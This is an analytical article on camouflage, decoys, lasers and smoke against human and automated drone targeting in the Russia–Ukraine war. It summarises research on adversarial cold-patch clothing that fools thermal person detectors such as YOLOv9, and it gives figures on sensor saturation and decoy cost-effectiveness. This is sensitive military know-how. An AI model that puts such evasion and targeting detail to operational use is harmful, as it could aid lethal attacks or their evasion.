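In May 2025, drones found a squad of Russian infantry advancing at night towards Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade near Lyman, although all of them had thermal blankets over their shoulders. Trench Art's *Russian Troops Are Hiding from Ukraine’s Deadly Night-Vision Drones* attributes their detection to poor blankets and inadequate training, since a leg, arm or head left outside the blanket is enough to reveal the wearer. Kyiv Post could not verify the time or place of footage of Russians in such "anti-drone raincoats".

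Some of the cloaks created cold spots against warmer ground, as in the third row of the table. Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British army colonel, said this contrast made the soldiers easier to target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's anti-drone cloaks are useless*. Some Russian suits reportedly sold for just $47, and price does seem to matter. When the American firm Thin Line Defense compared a $400 blanket with a $4 one, the expensive one hid its wearer, while the cheap one made him show up as a cold black shape. However, Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, described Russian soldiers who clearly did not understand how to use their equipment, a problem that better fabric wouldn't solve.

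These accounts have the same bias as the videos of striped trucks, because drone crews film the soldiers they find. A more informative case is from January 2026, when a Russian soldier in a $75 poncho that made him look rather like a penguin crossed open snow in daylight and died in an FPV strike. One shot from an attacking drone's thermal camera barely shows him. Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin* suggests that the Ukrainians may have spotted him first with a daylight camera. If so, the poncho hid his heat as intended, and he died because he relied on it against a camera that doesn't detect heat.

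### Drones that home on heat

In these cases a person was apparently watching the thermal video. Ukraine is also developing drones that guide themselves by heat, but the published work concerns interceptors, which attack other aircraft. Denys Lohvynenko, Brave1's head of drone development, said in March 2026 that "active work" was under way to fit interceptors with infrared seekers and that reliability was the main challenge, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Infrared-Guided Interceptor Drones for Automated Targeting*.

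Older infrared seekers steer towards a hot spot such as an engine exhaust. They measure its direction but little about its shape, so a hotter flare can draw them away. Khomenko explains in *Ukraine Is Building Drones That Hunt Targets on Their Own* that an imaging seeker produces a full thermal picture, which improves tracking and resistance to decoys. The software can check whether a bright point has wings around it, follow the whole outline if the engine is hidden, and use small differences in temperature.

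Some of the necessary parts are already in service. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Intercepting targets at 350 km/h* that the Litavr interceptor carries both a daytime and a thermal camera for its pilot. The ministry also reports combat tests near Kharkiv of a system that automates 95 per cent of an interception. According to its *Next-generation interceptors*, an operator selects a Shahed-type attack drone and gives the command, and the interceptor then identifies, tracks and engages the drone by itself.

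Success against aircraft would be weak evidence of success against infantry under blankets. An aircraft engine is far hotter than the sky behind it, and the sky is fairly uniform. A soldier may differ by only a few degrees from surroundings that include warm stones, animals and recently parked vehicles.

EurAsian Times' *Russia Bets On “Invisibility Suits” To Counter Ukrainian FVP Drones* presents the HiderX suits as an answer to FPV drones that lock on to targets autonomously. A suit that closely matches its background in thermal images could prevent a lock by removing the contrast that a tracker needs. But a poorly matched blanket can show up as a black shape, and once someone has marked that shape, the tracker can follow it as easily as a white one.

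### Covered people and vehicles in front of a detector

Nobody seems to have published a test of a fielded cloak against an attack drone's thermal detector. The closest substitute is an experiment from Tsinghua University in Beijing, described in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers stuck aerogel, a very light insulating material, to the outside of garments and filmed five volunteers wearing them as they turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 metres from a thermal camera. They then ran the YOLOv3 detector on 3,600 frames. A fully insulated garment reduced the detector's average precision by 22.8 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent for ordinary clothes. Insulating blocks reduced it by 28.3 per cent in a random arrangement and 64.6 per cent in a computed one.

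Full insulation blocked the most heat but had the least effect of the three, probably because a person with a dark torso still has a human outline. A hooded cloak that hides the limbs might do better. The test was also done at very short range from ground level, so the 22.8 per cent isn't an estimate for a drone overhead.

Wang and colleagues flew a drone over camouflaged models of tanks, missile vehicles and a jeep. A detector using only the thermal camera found 52 per cent of them. It missed a metal tank, which the researchers attribute to the low emissivity of metal. A real tank's steel is painted, and most paints emit heat well, so a detector may not miss real tanks for this reason. Every vehicle was camouflaged and very small in the picture, so it is unclear how many the detector would have missed without camouflage.

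The same team also added two cameras, one that separates 25 bands of red and near-infrared light and one that records polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which differs between smooth manufactured surfaces and foliage. Each camera had its own detector, and the system accepted a target if at least two detectors found it, or if one did with very high confidence. This raised the share of vehicles found to 70 per cent. The system processed each set of pictures in 16 milliseconds on a computer the drone could carry. To hide a vehicle from it, a cover would have to match the background's reflected light as well as its temperature. However, three cameras would add a lot to the price of a disposable drone.

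### Patterns made of cold patches

A newer Tsinghua experiment tested computed patterns against a more modern detector. For Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, the program chose where to place 36 aerogel squares, each 6 cm wide, and how to rotate them. The researchers fixed the squares inside a thin coat, so it looked ordinary to the eye but had dark squares in a thermal image. Eight volunteers took part, and YOLOv9 failed to find the wearer in this share of the pictures:

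| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 36 squares placed at random | 27% | 23% |
| 36 squares in computed positions | 80% | 77% |

The computed positions therefore mattered far more than the insulation. The coat kept most of its effect for five hours and in fog, but crossing the arms over the front cut the success rate for a standing person from 81 to 61 per cent. The pattern also faded in weather above about 30 °C, when the squares were nearly as warm as the body.

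Distance is a bigger obstacle on a battlefield, because the effect dropped quickly beyond 8 metres. On a drone's thermal camera with 640 pixels across a 40-degree view, a 6 cm square spans almost 7 pixels at 8 metres but only about half a pixel at 100 metres, where a person 1.7 metres tall still spans about 15. Until an attack drone was close, its camera would blur the squares into a slightly cooler coat.

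In *Thermal Topology Collapse*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reported an even higher success rate, 92.59 per cent in physical tests, with cold patches worn on clothes. They used smooth curved shapes because heat spreads and thermal cameras can't resolve fine detail. Their program needed only the detector's scores, not its internal numbers. They call theirs the first universal physical attack on infrared pedestrian detectors, meaning that one pattern works on different people without new computation. Calling it the first seems generous, since Zhu and colleagues had computed their 2022 pattern on thousands of pictures of different pedestrians and then tested it on five volunteers.

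Retraining helped only a little against the coat. In a digital test, adversarial training with the pattern in one of every ten pictures reduced the pattern's success rate from 86 to 75 per cent. When the researchers raised the share to two or three in ten, the detector's average precision on ordinary pictures fell by more than 10 per cent.

### From human viewers to models

Evidence from human viewers applies best to machine vision when a cover removes all contrast, because neither a person nor a model can distinguish a soldier from the ground in a picture where both produce the same signal. Established camouflage tests are useful here because they measure the signal itself. *A field-based method for evaluating thermal properties of static and mobile camouflage* (2018) measures thermal contrast outdoors, and *A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, from Belgium's military academy,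 covers visible light, two thermal bands and radar.

When some contrast remains, a person's ability to spot a target is a poor guide to whether a detector will find it. A Ukrainian pilot who sees a black, blanket-shaped patch moving across a field knows what it is. A detector trained on warm, upright pedestrians may score the patch low, because from above it has no visible arms or legs and its contrast is reversed. The footage from Lyman therefore doesn't show that software would have found those soldiers. With the Tsinghua coat, a person looking at the thermal image can see someone covered in dark squares, but the detector misses them.

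Human operators also use clues outside the target. Compacted snow is warmer than loose snow, so Ukrainian drone operators have learned to find well-camouflaged Russians by their footprints. A detector trained to put boxes around people would ignore the trail unless its developers had also labelled footprints.

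## Netting, foliage and decoy vehicles

Long before drones existed, armies designed camouflage nets and dummy vehicles to deceive people. *To Survive, Deceive* (War on the Rocks, 2021) reports that British engineers built 8,400 dummy vehicles and other devices for Operation Bertram in 1942. A detector that examines the picture before any person does can make different mistakes. It may miss a truck under a net that any soldier would find suspicious, or mark a dummy tank that a soldier would reject because no tracks lead up to it.

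### Partial occlusion

A net or a tree often hides only part of a vehicle, which engineers call partial occlusion. The detector loses the hidden features, and the leaves add edges that don't belong to a truck. How far the confidence score drops depends on which features are hidden as well as how many. If a model relies heavily on the cab, a branch over the cab may lower the score more than a net over the whole cargo bed.

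The Cove's *How to Protect Yourself from Enemy Drones*, a translated Ukrainian infantry guide on an Australian Army website, tells soldiers to use a net only if it completely hides the vehicle and its silhouette. The net should be wider than the vehicle, and its pattern and texture must match the ground, because a mismatch gives the position away. UNITED24 Media's *How Drone Warfare Is Forcing Ukraine to Rethink Military Uniforms* warns that draping a net over something is not enough to break up its shape.

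A net that doesn't match its surroundings is more likely to give a vehicle away to a person than to a detection model. If a crew covers a truck in a brown field with a bright green net wide enough to hide its outline, a drone pilot will probably guess that something valuable is underneath. A detector trained only to detect vehicles may give the net a very low score because the wheels and cab are hidden. Its developers could add "camouflage net" as a class, but the detector would then mark every net, including those over empty pits.

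Some nets physically stop the drone. The guide recommends metal mesh over equipment as protection from attack drones. The mesh works during the final approach, regardless of what the drone's software has recognised.

Developers can train a detector to handle partial occlusion by including partly hidden vehicles in its training pictures. They can photograph trucks under trees and nets, or paste leaves and blank rectangles over trucks in existing pictures while keeping the label "truck". If the cab is missing from some pictures and the wheels from others, the model can't do well in training by relying on either one, so it has to use whatever is visible.

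In an invented example, foliage hides each of four parts of a truck 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A model that can recognise a truck only by its cab finds 40 per cent of the trucks, while one that can recognise it from any of the four parts finds 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a branch that hides the cab often hides the front wheels too. The second model would also raise more false alarms.

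Labelling is also difficult because people cannot draw a box round a truck they cannot see. If a picture of a hidden truck enters the training set without a box, the training program treats the truck as background, and the model learns to ignore similar ones. Photographs of vehicles parked at known positions would avoid this, but they are harder to collect than frames from combat footage.

### A detector compared with human observers

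In *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment*, Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues (2025) examined whether software could replace slow and expensive camouflage trials that use human observers. The four researchers, three of whom worked at TNO, measured how closely a detector's certainty follows human performance. They used the standard pre-trained YOLOv4-tiny, a small and very fast detector.

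The main experiment used photographs of open bushland and of Amsterdam with a picture of a man pasted in. His suit was either one average colour or a blotchy computer-generated pattern, with colours taken from one of the two scenes. The detector's mean confidence was 0.85 for the plain suits and 0.55 for the patterned ones. Matching the colours to the scene lowered the mean from 0.77 to 0.63.

Six people, including two of the study's authors, then viewed 64 of the pictures four times each and pressed a key as soon as they found the man. The researchers also measured how conspicuous he was by how far away from him the observers could look and still recognise a person out of the corner of the eye. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation, the detector's confidence had a correlation of 0.76 with conspicuity and −0.65 with search time. People therefore tended to take longer to find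 the man when the detector was less confident.

The detector and the human observers no longer agreed at close range. One high-contrast pattern broke up the shape of the man's body, and in the city scene the detector scored him lower when he was near than when he was far away. The human observers could still recognise him from smaller parts of his body.

The researchers tested real occlusion with a 59-second film of a person walking through a forest in Dutch woodland camouflage. The detector found the person in the vast majority of the 950 frames, but its performance dropped significantly when the person knelt or partly hid behind a tree, and it missed the person squatting. The same six observers looked at 14 frames in which the detector's confidence ranged from 0.26 to 0.97. Their mean search times were all between 0.5 and 0.75 seconds. The detector's confidence correlated with conspicuity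 (0.58), but its correlation with search time (−0.30) was not statistically significant. A large drop in the detector's confidence could thus occur with almost no delay for human observers.

These results apply only loosely to trucks seen from a drone. The pasted pictures all showed one man from the front, and the researchers did not test views from above, bad weather or low light. They set the confidence threshold at 0.0001, far lower than a drone would normally use. In another experiment, the man had to be about 40 pixels tall in the city and 60 in the bush for the detector's mean confidence to reach 0.8. With the camera assumed earlier for the Hornet, a standing person appears that tall only within about 50 metres in the city and 33 metres in the bush. Van der Burg and colleagues note that newer versions of YOLO handle occlusion better.

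### The Russian claim about tree canopies

The Cove also advises crews to park under trees during long halts. Lenta.ru's *Влияние дронов с ИИ на маскировку в зоне СВО оценили* (2026), published in August by the Russian news site, claims that this no longer works because Russian drones with AI can find vehicles even under tree canopies. Its only source is the Telegram channel Voennaya Khronika ("Military Chronicle"), which was commenting on footage of a single strike that destroyed a Ukrainian Humvee carrying a RAK-12-SA rocket launcher.

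According to the channel, the software can detect a vehicle without a complete silhouette by combining less obvious clues, such as geometric shapes, parts of the vehicle, movement and changes between frames. This is technically plausible, because a moving drone films through different gaps in the leaves and software can add up weak evidence from many frames. If a detector has a 5 per cent chance of finding a hidden vehicle in each view, its chance of finding it at least once in 40 independent views is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87 per cent.

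False alarms add up in the same way. If the detector has a 0.5 per cent chance per view of marking something in an empty stretch of trees, it has an 18 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 40 views. If 2 of 100 stretches hide a vehicle, a drone that views each stretch 40 times would find one or two vehicles and raise about 18 false alarms. In practice it would find fewer vehicles and raise fewer false alarms, because successive frames look very similar, but a drone searching long lines of trees could still waste most of its attacks.

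The footage cannot show how the Russians found the Humvee. Lenta.ru doesn't name the drone or give any test results. A reconnaissance crew may have seen the launcher drive into the trees or fire its rockets, then passed its position to a pilot. If the Humvee was parked, it gave the software no movement to detect. Even if a model found it, one success doesn't show how many vehicles the software missed under other trees. The article's conclusion that AI makes hiding in woodland ineffective may well be true for thin foliage and a good detector, but the article doesn't justify it.

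### Inflatable, wooden and heated decoys

A decoy vehicle must display the features that camouflage is meant to hide. Ukrainian units build crude decoys from scrap or discarded equipment, and small workshops produce dummy vehicles and weapons. The Czech company Inflatech makes full-size inflatable copies of Abrams and Leopard tanks and Patriot air defence systems, according to taz's *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*. The company also offers heat sources to attract Russian reconnaissance. Open's *Carri armati e aerei da combattimento gonfiabili dalla Cina* (2026) cites a May 2025 report in The Times that the British army was sending Ukraine inflatable tanks. Russia's unarmed Gerbera and Parodiya drones are also decoys, but are built to deceive radar.

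In November 2026 several outlets reported on a Telegraph investigation into Russia's purchases of Chinese inflatables. One manufacturer, Gauss, sells copies of jets, tanks, artillery and missile launchers, and claims that some imitate the heat and radio signals of the originals. According to El Español's *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), suppliers also offer shelters that give off heat as if they held equipment. In a Gauss advertisement described in Interia's *Wielkie zakupy u sojusznika, Rosja zaopatruje się na potęgę. Nowe ustalenia*, a woman says a customer ordered 500 inflatable tanks and then asked for heating pads and metallic paint. The advertisement is not good evidence that the order was placed or of how well the decoys perform.

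Heating pads on a decoy tank may fool a person who expects a tank to appear as a warm shape on a thermal display. To fool a detector trained on thermal images, the warm patches may also have to be in the right places, such as over the engine. The pads would have to keep a believable contrast with the ground as it warms and cools.

How much Russia spends on decoys is unclear. TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* explains that the customs category for these imports, worth at least $121.8 million, also covers camping equipment and other civilian inflatables. taz and Interia treat roughly €110 million or $120 million of the imports as decoys. Russian media gave a firmer but much older figure, reporting that the country spent almost $600,000 on decoys in 2021.

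Prices for individual decoys also vary widely. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) gives the highest. Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Some Chinese inflatable aircraft | Several hundred dollars | TechRadar |
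| High-end inflatable armoured vehicle | $10,000–100,000 | Maurin |
| Mass-produced FPV drone, without special sensor or explosive | $400 | Maurin |
| FPV drone with thermal camera, 2024 | About $2,500 | Maurin |
| Javelin anti-tank missile, 2021 | $216,717 | Maurin |

A $10,000 inflatable tank would have to draw 25 of the $400 drones, or four of those with thermal cameras, to recover its cost. A single Javelin fired at it would cost more than 20 times as much as the decoy. A dummy that costs a few hundred dollars roughly breaks even with the first FPV drone it draws. These comparisons leave out the value of any real tank the drone would otherwise have hit, and the time the enemy spends checking whether a target is genuine.

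### Whom the decoys deceived

On 26 January 2026 Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, flew a BM-35 attack drone into a dummy F-16 made of rubber or wood at Kanatovo airfield, about 200 km behind the front. The drone's video showed that the dummy's air intake was the wrong shape and its wings drooped, and Rubicon admitted hitting a fake, according to Večernji list's *VIDEO Neugodno iznenađenje*.

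The article doesn't say whether a person or a model chose the target, but it reports that Russia's long-range drones increasingly carry Starlink terminals, which would let a pilot watch the video throughout the flight. A person therefore probably saw the dummy before impact and either took it for a real F-16 or attacked it anyway. At 400 metres, a 15-metre F-16 seen from the side would be about 42 pixels long on the camera assumed for the Hornet, and a metre-wide air intake would be about three pixels wide. A pilot or a detector could easily miss the wrong shape until the last few seconds.

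Two other cases more clearly involve human judgement, but the weapons were not drones. Wooden copies of HIMARS, an American rocket launcher, drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles, taz reports. People normally choose a Kalibr's target before launch, so the copies presumably deceived whoever studied the reconnaissance pictures. Earlier in the war, mannequins in a trench south of Kharkiv drew fire from Russian tanks, according to War on the Rocks' *Next-Generation Decoys for the Marine Corps* (2024). Decoys attracted real weapons in all three incidents, but none of the incidents is evidence that a vision model mistook a decoy for a real target.

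Ukraine also has real F-16s that cannot fly, many of which the United States supplied for ground training. It can use these as decoys, and neither a pilot nor a model could tell one from a working fighter by its shape.

### How many attacks decoys absorb

When a model selects the targets, the value of decoys depends heavily on how many it accepts as real. Suppose an area contains 100 vehicles and 50 decoys, and a model accepts every vehicle and 80 per cent of the decoys. It directs 100 attacks at vehicles and 40 at decoys, so the decoys absorb about 29 per cent of the attacks (40 ÷ 140). If the model accepts only 20 per cent of the decoys after retraining, they absorb about 9 per cent (10 ÷ 110).

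This calculation assumes equal exposure, meaning that a drone is as likely to see any given decoy as any given vehicle. It also assumes one attack on each object that the model accepts. In practice, soldiers hide their vehicles and leave decoys where drones will see them. If drones see each decoy *e* times as often as each vehicle, and the model accepts a fraction *v* of vehicles and *a* of decoys, the share of attacks on decoys is

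50*ea* ÷ (100*v* + 50*ea*)

The table gives the results for four invented cases.

| Case | Attacks on vehicles | Attacks on decoys | Share on decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 40 | 29% |
| After retraining | 100 | 10 | 9% |
| After retraining, decoys seen three times as often | 100 | 30 | 23% |
| After retraining, model also rejects 30% of vehicles | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

In the last case, the model wastes few attacks, but it misses 30 vehicles that it would previously have attacked. This could happen if the decoys are so realistic that the model cannot learn to reject them without also rejecting some real vehicles. The decoys would then still protect vehicles, although few drones would hit the decoys.

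### Maurin's argument for deceiving the automated chain

Military writing usually describes decoys as a way to deceive people. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame*, for example, explains that physical decoys mislead enemy analysts into treating them as legitimate targets. In October 2026 Maurin argued that an army has to create false signals as well as hide, and that these signals should be designed to deceive the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision as well as the enemy commander. He reasons that hiding alone no longer protects moving troops because sensors cover so much of the battlefield. He would judge the results by whether the enemy spends more than the deceiver and whether the deceiver's troops gain freedom to act. He suggests that even a decoy the software rejects could use up some of its capacity or an analyst's attention.

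Maurin's own evidence comes from January 2025, when his unit didn't know who held a trench near Pokrovsk and he made a fake radio call pretending to be in it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed Russian soldiers coming out to check. He acknowledges that this was a human reaction and that the effect on automated classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result". He also points out that not every targeting chain is automated.

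His company could benefit if armies adopted his proposal, though he is open about its weaknesses. He thinks the ideal decoy against FPV drones would be a disposable device that imitates heat and radio signals and costs a fraction of $400. He says no one has documented such cheap devices in use.

The enemy can also train its models on known decoys. Maurin accepts that a system trained on confirmed examples will recognise a known fake, and expects this to happen soon. A drone that dives on a decoy films it at closer and closer range until impact, so even a successful decoy can give the enemy useful pictures. Mass production makes the problem worse, because if hundreds of inflatable tanks share one design, pictures of a few may be enough to expose the rest. Gauss already shows its tanks in promotional videos. Hand-built wooden dummies vary more, although many are less convincing.

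Retraining on these pictures works only if someone labels them correctly. If a crew reports a burning dummy as a destroyed tank and the footage enters the training set with that label, the next model may accept similar dummies more readily. The decoy must also look different from a real target at the distance where the model selects one. A badly shaped air intake is little help when it covers three pixels, and an F-16 that cannot fly may have no visible defect. Developers would then have to use other clues, such as whether the aircraft has moved since the last reconnaissance flight, which a single picture cannot show.

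## Blinding the camera with light and smoke

Strong light and thick smoke keep the target out of the camera's image. A painted truck or an inflatable tank still appears in the image, so developers can photograph the disguise and retrain their models on it. Light and smoke can interrupt every stage of guidance that relies on a camera, including a target lock that paint would not break, but only while they last.

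### How light saturates a sensor

Each pixel in a camera collects electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it during an exposure, up to a fixed limit. *Learning to See Through Flare* (Peng, Gemar and colleagues, 2025) models a sensor whose pixels hold up to 25,500 electrons. If one pixel receives enough light to produce 30,000 electrons and the pixel next to it enough to produce 300,000, both record 25,500 and the difference is lost. Small pixels generally hold less charge, so intense light saturates them more easily, according to *Automatic Suppression of Intense Monochromatic Light in Electro-Optical Sensors*. This is a disadvantage for the small, cheap cameras on disposable drones.

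A distant lamp ought to cover only a few pixels, but dirt, grease and scratches on the lens scatter its light into halos and streaks. Automatic exposure may also darken the whole picture, which hides dim objects far from the lamp.

*Fresnel Diffraction Model for Laser Dazzling Spots* describes dazzling as a transient and reversible change in the sensor. According to Peng and colleagues, permanently damaging a silicon sensor typically takes a million to a billion times as much light as saturating it.

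A bright spot doesn't necessarily stop a detector from working. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) added round spots of light to driving pictures 1,242 pixels wide and 375 high. The spots were 374 to 750 pixels across, so even the smallest were about as tall as the picture. The detector's average precision dropped to 61.53 per cent, a serious loss for a car, but it evidently still found many objects away from the brightest area. A drone on its final approach is more vulnerable because it needs to see one particular object, and a light shining from that object covers the pixels that show it.

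### How smoke removes contrast

Smoke blocks part of the light from the scene and adds light of its own by scattering. If it lets through a fraction *t* of the light, a truck of brightness *B*₁ and a road of brightness *B*₂ appear as

*tB*₁ + (1 − *t*)*S* and *tB*₂ + (1 − *t*)*S*

where *S* is the brightness of the smoke. The smoke adds the same amount to both, so the difference between truck and road shrinks to *t*(*B*₁ − *B*₂).

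If the truck and road differ in brightness by 60 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, and the smoke lets through 30 per cent of the light (*t* = 0.3), a difference of 18 levels remains. Doubling the thickness of the smoke squares *t*, which leaves about 5 levels, close to the random noise of a cheap camera. Doubling it again leaves half a level, so the camera usually records the same number for both.

Retraining can help with the first of these pictures, because developers can add smoky images to the training set and the model can learn to use weaker edges. It can't help with the last, because a model's output depends only on the picture it receives. If a road with a truck and an empty road produce identical pictures, any model must give the same answer for both. Retraining could change that answer from "no truck" to "truck", but the model would then also report a truck on the empty road.

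The same limit applies to software that repairs saturated pictures. Peng and colleagues trained a network to fill in the saturated area using what it had learned from other images. The result may look convincing, but if the glare covered the whole truck, the network could fill the area with road.

### Infrared lamps on Shahed drones

The clearest case of a light used against cameras is on Russian drones. Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with Shahed-type drones, a long-range Iranian design it builds as the Geran, and Ukraine increasingly sends small interceptor drones to ram them or explode beside them. On 2 January 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian military radio expert known as "Flash", published a photograph of a small square module on a Shahed's wing. He said it was an infrared spotlight, the first he had seen on such a drone, and was meant "to dazzle anti-aircraft drones and aircraft".

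Ukrainska Pravda's *Infrared spotlight detected on Russian Shahed drone, likely to evade Ukrainian interceptors* reports that he suggested another purpose in comments below a Facebook post. The lamp might make the Shahed a beacon for other drones with cameras to follow. This is plausible because Russia had already been fitting Shaheds with cameras and with radio modems that link them in a network.

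The position of the infrared lamps doesn't show whether they are meant to blind interceptors or guide other drones. Fenix Insight's *Infrared dazzlers on Geran OWA-UAVs* reports them on the wingtip fences of several crashed Geran-2 and Geran-3 drones. An interceptor usually chases a Shahed from behind, which is also where a following drone would be, so a rear-facing lamp could serve either purpose. Timing would be better evidence, because a beacon has to shine for much of the flight and a dazzler only when an interceptor is near. But Fenix Insight says it is unclear whether the lamps stay on permanently, an operator activates them or the drone does so itself. Blinding interceptors seems the more likely purpose, since Russia was adding other defences against them at the time, such as rear-view cameras. A beacon would also make the Shahed visible to Ukrainians with night-vision equipment for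 much of the flight.

### Which cameras the lamps affect

Reports disagree about whether the lamps can blind thermal cameras. Militarnyi's *Russians Equipped Shahed with Infrared Searchlight to Blind Ukrainian Pilots* says that thermal cameras, including those on interceptors, do not respond to them. prm.ua's *Russia found a way to blind air defenses* (2026) cites Beskrestnov as saying that the light creates a strong "glow" in both night-vision cameras and thermal imagers, although his quoted remarks in the other reports don't mention thermal imagers. Trud's *Русия тества нова система за защита от дронове Shahed*, relaying Defense Express, suggests the lamp is also meant to counter interceptors with thermal guidance.

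Militarnyi is right about thermal cameras. The lamps appear to be ordinary infrared LEDs, which emit near-infrared light at about a tenth of the wavelength that thermal cameras detect. Thermal cameras also usually have germanium lenses, which block near-infrared light. The lamp warms up when on, so a thermal camera might show it as a small warm spot, but this would make the Shahed slightly easier to find. The confusion probably comes from the word "infrared", which covers both bands.

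112.ua's *Russia equips Shaheds with floodlights* says that most night-vision cameras used by Ukrainian mobile groups and interceptor drones are sensitive to near-infrared light, and a strong lamp could saturate them. The same reasoning applies to the other light sources and the smoke listed in the table.

| Countermeasure | Daylight camera with infrared filter | Near-infrared camera | Thermal camera |
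|---|---|---|---|
| Near-infrared lamp | Little effect | Can saturate | No effect |
| Visible laser | Can saturate | Can usually saturate | No effect |
| Laser in the thermal band | No effect | No effect | Can saturate |
| Ordinary smoke | Removes contrast | Removes contrast | Often only a small effect |
| Smoke designed for several bands | Removes contrast | Removes contrast | Removes contrast |

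Thermal cameras can also be dazzled, though by a very different device from an LED on a wingtip. *Dazzling Evaluation of the Impact of a High-Repetition-Rate CO2 Pulsed Laser* covers a carbon dioxide laser, whose light lies in the thermal band and can saturate or damage infrared imaging devices.

Whether the lamps help a Shahed depends on the interceptor's camera. The Ukrainian Sting interceptor had a thermal camera when it shot down a Shahed-107 in December 2025, according to The EurAsian Times' *Russia Unleashes Shahed-107! Ukraine’s Interceptor Drone “Stings” Brand New Iranian Kamikaze UAV*. The lamps would not blind such a camera. They make least sense on the jet-powered Geran-3. Serzh Marko, a veteran drone operator, said in November 2026 that the heat of such drones makes them prime targets for infrared interceptors, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Massive thermal footprint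 leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026).

Militarnyi thinks Russia intended the lamps mainly for use against helicopter pilots, because their night-vision goggles amplify near-infrared light. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in September 2025 that helicopters sometimes shot down up to 40 per cent of the drones in their areas, which would give Russia a good reason to target the pilots. But modern goggles have built-in protection against bright light, and Militarnyi concludes that only actual use will show how well the lamps work.

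In the only result reported so far, infrared lamps failed to protect Shaheds from interceptor drones. Ukraine's 39th Coastal Defence Brigade used interceptors to destroy six Shaheds crossing the Dnipro in January 2026, some of which carried the lamps, according to ArmyInform's *Cameras and infrared spotlights didn’t help* (2026). The brigade credited its tactics. The article doesn't specify which cameras the interceptors used, whether the lamps were on or how many other Shaheds got through, so it doesn't show how much effect the lamps had. The lamps have been seen in use, but their ability to blind interceptors is still only claimed.

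A lamp on the target also shows where the target is. Glare may hide the Shahed's outline and prevent a detector from classifying it, but software could still steer towards the middle of the glare. A laser beside the target doesn't give away the target's position in this way.

### Lasers at Novorossiysk and on the front

On the night of 22–23 May 2026, someone on a vessel in Novorossiysk harbour filmed blue beams sweeping towards a Ukrainian drone as it flew at a Russian warship. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* interprets the beams as laser dazzlers and reports that the drone struck anyway. Russian forces appear to have used such lights in the port since at least November 2025, but the type of laser is unconfirmed.

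The result of the strike is less certain. Ukraine's drone forces said they had damaged the frigate Admiral Essen, but a day later the General Staff named the patrol ship Pytlivyi instead. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Claims Attack on Russian Frigate Admiral Essen* (2026) found the official footage inconclusive and noted that nobody had reported the extent of any damage.

Laser Wars gives several possible reasons why the beams failed. Video from the drone shows the ship's machinery glowing against cooler water, which suggests a thermal camera, and a visible laser cannot saturate one. The drone may also have flown to stored coordinates, which would have let it reach a moored ship without a camera. Fog weakened the beams, and the crew had only seconds to aim at a fast, low target. Any one of these might have been enough. The strike is good evidence that a visible laser is an unreliable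 defence against this kind of drone, but little evidence of how the same laser would affect an FPV drone with a daylight camera on a clear night.

Khomenko, in *China-Linked Laser Weapons Now Targeting Ukrainian Long-Range Drones*, identifies a Chinese-made laser in Russian service as the Low-Altitude Laser Defending System and gives estimated ranges of 1.5 km for destroying a drone and up to 3 km for "optical disruption". Russian footage released in August 2025 appears to show the laser destroying a Ukrainian FP-1 long-range drone, but the 3 km range for blinding is only a claim.

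The figure is physically believable, since saturating a sensor takes far less light than burning through a wing. But dazzling works only if the drone's camera is facing the laser and sensitive to its light, and the drone is relying on that camera at the time. Losing the picture 3 km from the target may not matter to a long-range drone that uses its camera only for the last few hundred metres. Ukraine also has lasers that destroy drones. CBS News' *Ukraine says it has intercepted a Russian jet-powered drone with a laser* (2026) reports that, according to a presidential adviser, one had shot down a Russian jet-powered drone for the first time. Such shootdowns are not evidence about dazzling, because a drone that a laser has burned through cannot recover when the beam moves away.

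Laser dazzlers on tanks are still a proposal. The War Zone's *Laser Dazzlers For Defending Tanks Against Marauding Drones Are An Untapped Countermeasure* argues that they would be cheap, would never run out of ammunition and would work at short range, where weather weakens the beam less. It adds that FPV drones fly so fast that briefly losing the picture can send one off course. An earlier Soviet system, Shtora-1, used infrared lamps on tanks to disrupt the guidance of anti-tank missiles. The Australian company EOS says it has successfully tested a dazzler on one of its gun turrets against the cameras of typical drones. International law would allow dazzlers, because a 1995 protocol bans lasers designed to blind people permanently but allows lasers to be used against optical equipment.

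The War Zone's argument is strongest for a drone with a pilot, who can do very little without a picture. Software that has locked onto a target can keep the drone on course through a short interruption. The article acknowledges that advances in autonomy will cause problems for some drone defences, but it doesn't explain how they would affect dazzlers.

### Smoke on the battlefield

Smoke is the most widely observed of these countermeasures. The War Zone's *Russian troops deploy huge smokescreen to hide from marauding drones* describes a video in which about a dozen Russian vehicles lay thick white smoke ahead of an advance on Bilohorivka in the Luhansk region. Russia has also used smoke to protect the Kerch Bridge, and Ukrainian crews have fired smoke canisters from Bradley fighting vehicles. A Russian Telegram channel claimed that the Bilohorivka smokescreen kept Ukrainian drones from detecting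 the advance and helped Russian troops take several positions, but The War Zone could not confirm this.

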